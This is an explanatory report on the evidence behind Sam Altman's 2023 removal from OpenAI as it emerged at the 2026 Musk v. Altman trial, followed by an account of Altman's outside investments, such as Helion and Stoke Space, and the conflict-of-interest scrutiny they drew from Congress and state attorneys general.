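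The deposition also complicates the story about Toner, because Sutskever had once supported her departure and discussed it with Altman. If Altman did invent McCauley's opinion, he did so to someone already open to the idea, but it would still have been a lie to one director about another. This accusation is better founded than most of the memo because it doesn't depend on Murati, since Sutskever heard Altman's claim directly and McCauley knows what she had said.

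### How the Y Combinator claim reached the board

In his memo to the directors, Sutskever claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out "for similar behaviors", and that he had been creating chaos, starting lots of new projects and pitting people against each other.

Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. He never asked Lightcap whether her account was right. The directors were therefore reading Sutskever's version of Murati's version of what Lightcap had said, and Lightcap may have heard it from somebody else. The memo's claim that Stripe, a payments company, had "essentially fired" Brockman also came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check that either.

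The Journal did better because it got Graham and Livingston to comment. Its profile supports part of the memo's claim. Y Combinator's leaders did ask Altman to leave, mainly over his outside projects. The profile also describes tension over his rule that other partners could not run their own funds while he kept his, but it does not report that he pitted people against each other at Y Combinator. That was the complaint about him at OpenAI, and it may have been added to the Y Combinator story as people retold it. It may also be true of Y Combinator, and the Journal did not find it.

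Toner went further on a podcast in May 2024, Silicon UK reported. She said that Altman was "actually fired" from Y Combinator, using the word that Graham had rejected five months earlier, and that the complaints at Loopt were about "deceptive and chaotic behaviour". The Journal had used the same phrase in its profile, so she was probably repeating the profile and not confirming it independently. Taylor, by then the chair of OpenAI's board, replied that the company was "disappointed" that she kept returning to these issues, and cited the WilmerHale review.

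Zvi read the excerpt as vindicating the board. He argued that if the article was accurate, any responsible board would have removed Altman, and that either the directors had a duty to fire him or they were "outright lying" about what happened. Sutskever's deposition, six months later, pointed to a third possibility, that the directors honestly believed second-hand accounts that were partly wrong. This is a weaker defense of Altman where the directors dealt with him themselves, as when he told them that the safety board had approved three features.

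### The GPT-4 Turbo review

According to one accusation in the memo, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, then a new version of GPT-4, did not need to go through a review by the deployment safety board. This seems to be the body called the joint safety board in Hagey's excerpt.

Sutskever could not vouch for any of this. Murati had supplied all the screenshots in that part of the memo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he testified that "back then, I thought I knew it."

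Murati could say more because Altman had made the statement to her. At the trial on 6 May 2026, the court watched her video deposition, in which a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it. She answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Peters (2026) reported the exchange for The Verge in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

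Murati knew firsthand what Altman had told her, but she relied on Kwon for what the lawyers had concluded, and his account differed from Altman's. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, but the excerpt makes that less likely, since it reported that the company's top lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him. Zvi thought that skipping the review was "not crazy" and that the offence was misreporting the lawyer's opinion.

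Other outlets have reported much the same about the safety reviews. The New Yorker's investigation covered both the unapproved GPT-4 features and the India test, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called the test one of the red flags that led to the firing. This is only modest confirmation, because all these accounts may come from the same few directors and documents.

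The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that senior employees had described Altman as psychologically abusive, and that their complaints were a major factor in the board's decision. This report is more useful on the management complaints because it appeared long before Hagey's excerpt.

### Murati's change of sides

Murati's complaints predated the crisis. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing, which Murati apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly: "I don't want to find out from others". She also objected that the company's top goal had become $100 million in revenue, however it got there.

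In the deposition she stood by these criticisms and called her concerns "completely management related". But she also testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone can think her boss is deceptive and also think that firing him over a weekend, with no explanation, will destroy the company.

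Her text messages make her look less like a bystander. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked how the talks with the board were going, she replied, "Directionally very bad." She told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and her signature was first on the employee letter.

One of the messages also qualifies Hagey's account. According to Zvi's summary of the excerpt, the directors asked Murati to run the company without telling her why they had fired Altman. But in the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", so they had apparently explained the firing to her by then, although she may not have found the explanation good enough.

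According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the firing and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor. In Toner's account, Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support would have done so. Toner said Murati was watching for which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in this version, since it moves some of the blame for the board's defeat onto Murati. But the directors had built much of their case on Murati's evidence without making sure that she would defend it in public.

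### The directors and Altman's denial

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). What Sutskever and Murati told the directors strengthened their existing worries about Altman's deceit and his "resistance" to oversight.

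Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on this point. Their testimony also supports the excerpt's report that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT in advance.

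McCauley gave a similar reason for acting. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She doubted that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get "a lot higher". She also gave second-hand testimony. The board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, and after the firing she heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

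Under cross-examination on 12 May, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

The four witnesses against Altman were not fully independent of one another, because Sutskever got much of his case from Murati, and Toner and McCauley got some of theirs from both. But each of the four also described their own dealings with Altman, and a general denial does not account for those.

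### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The trial therefore did not decide who was right about the firing.

Musk claimed that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached the nonprofit's charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that jurors found both claims barred by the statute of limitations, so they did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. They also did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint about the for-profit conversion, Fortune (2026) noted. Altman's firing came up only as evidence, and the finding that Musk missed a deadline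 does not show whether jurors believed Altman or the people who had fired him. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

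## Altman's investments and conflicts of interest

Some of the directors who fired Altman felt they knew too little about his private investments to tell how he might gain from the deals he pursued for OpenAI. He can gain without direct equity in OpenAI because it does business with companies in which he owns shares. If a contract with OpenAI makes investors think more highly of one of those companies, his shares in it rise in value, whether or not the contract turns out well for OpenAI.

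### How an OpenAI deal can enrich Altman

The clearest example is Helion, a startup in Everett, Washington, that is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which no company has yet made commercially viable. Altman has owned shares in Helion since 2014 and chaired its board from 2015. In 2021 he invested another $375 million, his largest investment in any startup. At the Musk v. Altman trial on 12 May 2026, he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company, GeekWire reported. His stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to financial disclosures in the case.

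Altman's stake in Helion was worth about 30% of the company's $5.4 billion valuation in its January 2025 funding round. He later proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. At that price, his stake would have been worth around $10 billion even after dilution by new investors, adding about $8 billion to his wealth on paper.

OpenAI said no, and Helion raised money elsewhere at a lower valuation. Helion (2026) announced on 4 June that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. If Altman's share had stayed near 30%, his stake would have been worth about $4.5 billion, still more than twice its value six months earlier.

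Altman can't easily sell shares in a private company, but he can borrow against them. He has pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan Chase, and uses the money to invest in more companies. A higher valuation for Helion could therefore be useful to him well before it sells any electricity.

OpenAI has also made two power agreements with Helion. Altman testified that the first, in 2024, gave OpenAI "the opportunity" to buy power in future, and that OpenAI has never bought or received any. In April 2026, Jin and Clark described in the Journal an agreement, apparently the second, that gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarized the article and noted that this is the output of about 25 Hoover Dams.

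A right to buy Helion's power may make sense for OpenAI, since its data centres need enormous amounts of electricity and it need not pay for power that Helion never produces. But the contract also helps Helion, which has cited it in conversations with prospective investors. Nobody outside those conversations can say how much it added to the June valuation. Helion also had an agreement to supply Microsoft from 2028, and its latest prototype had reached the company's highest temperatures yet.

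Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for Musk, testified that a Helion deal had "raised eyebrows" because Altman and Brockman were both investors and the technology was speculative. The Verge's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman* reports that she recalled taking her concerns to the board. If she did so before leaving the board in March 2023, OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion more than a year before the Journal revealed the talks.

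### The June 2024 investigation

Jin, Dotan and Hagey (2024) revealed the talks in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*. Using company filings and their own reporting, they calculated that Altman controlled holdings worth at least $2.8 billion early that year. This isn't quite the same as his personal fortune, because a fund he controls can also hold other people's money. By his own estimate, Altman and his venture funds had invested in more than 400 companies.

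The article was also the first to report Altman's borrowing from JPMorgan, which had let him put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. Borrowing to invest is rare among venture capitalists because so many startups fail, and the debt remains when they do. OpenAI was paying him $65,000 a year at the time.

Jin and colleagues found that a growing number of Altman's companies were customers or partners of OpenAI, which put him on both sides of some deals. Others stood to profit from the broader AI boom. Apex Security planned to sell security software to companies using products such as ChatGPT, and Exowatt was working on clean energy for AI data centres. These investments are weaker evidence of a conflict, because almost any technology investor would have made money from AI's growth.

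Reddit, the online discussion site, was a more direct case. Altman and entities he controlled owned 7.6% of it when OpenAI agreed in May 2024 to pay for its content. Reddit's shares rose 10% after the announcement, increasing the value of his stake by $69 million to $754 million. OpenAI said in a blog post that he hadn't led the talks.

The trial produced firmer figures for the portfolio. On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's investments, worth a total of more than $2 billion, in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The list included nine companies. Helion was the largest holding, followed by the payments company Stripe at $633 million and the anti-ageing drug company Retro Biosciences at $258 million, according to The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes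 Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI*. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025.

The Journal apparently published a larger count in June 2026. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) says the Journal identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. The article is a sensational Chinese retelling whose headline calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine, so its numbers may be unreliable. Still, "at least ten" is plausible given the nine companies on the court's list, particularly if it includes deals still under discussion. The same article put his Helion stake at $4.1 billion or more after the June funding round. It also said the value of his shares in Cerebras, a chip company that had won a large order from OpenAI, had risen more than sixfold since December.

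### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund raised a different problem because Altman owned it, although its name suggested that OpenAI did. The company launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies and said that OpenAI would manage it.

According to Hagey's 2025 book excerpt, one of the directors was at a dinner party in the summer of 2023 when they overheard a complaint that the OpenAI Startup Fund's profits were not going to OpenAI's investors. The directors asked Altman about it, and over several months they learned that he owned the fund personally. OpenAI executives first told them that this was for tax reasons, and later that it had been the quickest way to set up the fund and was only temporary.

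OpenAI said that Altman earned no fees or profits from the fund. Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an unsigned online dossier, credits him with carried interest (a fund manager's share of the profits) in a fund of about $175 million. An anonymous dossier is poor evidence against a company's explicit denial, and both could be true if he was entitled to a share but never took it. OpenAI moved the fund out of his control in spring 2024.

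Even if Altman made no money, the directors had a fair complaint. They were responsible for overseeing him, and they learned by chance that he owned a fund with OpenAI's name. By the time they fired him, they had spent months getting a clear answer about it.

### Helion and Stoke Space in the April 2026 article

Jin and Clark published *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own* on 16 April 2026, when OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering at a valuation of around $850 billion.

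They reported that Altman had wanted OpenAI to lead Helion's funding round, which was expected to reach $1 billion, when Helion was short of cash and behind on its promises. Its prototype, Polaris, had missed a 2024 target for generating net power, and Helion had not set a new date, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026). OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

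Altman had also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. Helion's June announcement lists SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 among its existing shareholders. SoftBank would have had an obvious reason not to disappoint Altman during the OpenAI negotiations, but this doesn't show that it invested to please him, and Jin and Clark did not report that he made the investment a condition of anything.

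The other main case was Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Kent, Washington. In summer 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake, and that the two companies put data centres in space. In *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?*, Goel summarised an earlier Journal report that presented the talks as a possible challenge to Musk's SpaceX. Jin and Clark added that Altman was already a shareholder. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the family office that manages the couple's wealth.

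Wallstreetcn reported that some of OpenAI's directors did not know about the Stoke talks. If so, this is more serious than the Helion proposal, which OpenAI's staff were able to examine and reject. In February 2026 Altman called data centres in space "ridiculous", which surprised some people involved in the talks. After the Journal began asking questions, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active.

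OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman had helped found. He sits on its board but owns no shares in it, according to Business Today.

Jin and Clark also reported that some OpenAI shareholders had privately begun to question whether Altman should lead the company through an IPO, and had suggested Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, as a possible successor. They attributed this to people familiar with the matter and did not say how many shareholders were involved. OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman. Taylor also said he supported him, calling him "uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

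### What recusal covered

Taylor defended Altman in the 2024 article, saying that he had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". At the trial on 11 May 2026, Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to the Journal article *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026). The board that took over after the crisis created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers and strengthened its conflict policy, but never published the details.

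Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it meant leaving other people to decide whether to go ahead with a deal and to sign off on its final terms.

He seems to have kept his word by that definition. There is no evidence that he took part in either step, and OpenAI's refusal to invest is good evidence that other people made the decision. He also testified that he knew of the March 2026 power agreement but not its details, as one would expect if he had stayed out of it.

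The definition is so narrow that Altman could propose an investment, argue for it and suggest a price, then leave the room for the vote. Jin and Clark reported that he did make the proposal, and the employees assessing it would have known that their chief executive wanted it. He also testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. Until March 2026, he also chaired a company that hoped to sell OpenAI energy.

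Other descriptions of his recusal were broader. In 2024 Jin and colleagues reported that he had recused himself from the "deal talks" with Helion, and Outlook Business reported his testimony that he had avoided discussions where a conflict could arise. It is hard to see how he could have stayed out of discussions about an investment he had proposed.

According to the House Oversight Committee, OpenAI's president, Brockman, held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. That doesn't mean Brockman decided on the Helion proposal, but a policy that recused only Altman would not have been enough, because the people left to decide could also have financial ties to him.

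Altman was more involved in the Reddit deal. Molo questioned him about his part in negotiating it and put its value at $200 million. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. OpenAI's statement that he did not lead the talks may be accurate, but it left readers to assume that he had stayed out of them. In his favour, directors who know about an executive's stake and still ask him to negotiate have openly accepted the conflict, as a board is supposed to be able to do. That is different from learning about the Startup Fund at a dinner party.

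Outsiders can't tell whether Altman followed OpenAI's policy, since it is not public. His definition of recusal may match the policy, in which case the policy is rather weak. If the policy also covers proposals and negotiations, he may have broken it or had the board's permission.

A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and had left Helion's board in March so that the companies could explore working together. Leaving the board did not change his shareholding, which is the source of the financial conflict.

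### Congress and the states respond

On 8 May 2026, three weeks after Jin and Clark's article, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. The committee was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they have invested in. Comer asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee, and for its conflict-of-interest policies and related documents going back to 2015, all by 22 May.

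Comer relied heavily on the Journal but changed its account of the firing. Jin and Clark wrote that Altman's potential conflicts "contributed to" his removal, and that "some directors" felt unable to judge how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Comer wrote that the board asked Altman to step down "due to" how little it knew about his investments and his failure to disclose them. He thus presented one of several complaints as the reason for the firing and attributed some directors' view to the whole board. The directors themselves had cited a general loss of trust, which covers undisclosed investments but also the complaints about Toner, the safety reviews and Altman's management.

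The letter also describes the proposed Helion investment without mentioning that OpenAI turned it down or that Altman had recused himself from the decision. Both facts are relevant to an inquiry into whether charitable money is being used to push up valuations, since OpenAI put no money into Helion in this case.

Wieder also slightly changed Jin and Clark's account in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*, a Los Angeles Times report. He correctly wrote that conflicts were behind the firing "in part", but he wrote that OpenAI had never disclosed the audit committee's "findings". Jin and Clark had said only that the details of the conflict policy were secret, not that the committee had investigated Altman and reached any findings.

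On 12 May a group of Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Wegmann and colleagues named six states in the Journal, but the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* gives the final number as ten, led by Montana. The Journal may therefore have seen the letter before everyone had signed.

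The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's IPO documents closely. They argued that because he had no direct equity, his interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's financial performance. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) explained that they were particularly worried about state pension funds, which would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the shares entered pooled funds that pensions hold.

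Neither letter independently confirms the Journal's reporting, because both cite it. As political context, Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration the year before, and Musk owned a competitor to OpenAI. But Altman was also an ally of President Trump, and questions about disclosure are ordinary before an IPO.

OpenAI filed its IPO paperwork confidentially with the SEC on 8 June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The public version of such a filing would normally disclose an executive's dealings with the company, but Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026. As of early December, neither the House committee nor the SEC appears to have announced any findings about his investments.

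In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October, Altman called it a mistake not to have taken equity in OpenAI and said that going without had become a "big trust-destroying thing", according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). He said his only exposure to the company was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment in Y Combinator. Equity would give him a direct interest in OpenAI's success, as the attorneys general wanted, but he would still profit whenever an OpenAI deal raised the value of Helion.
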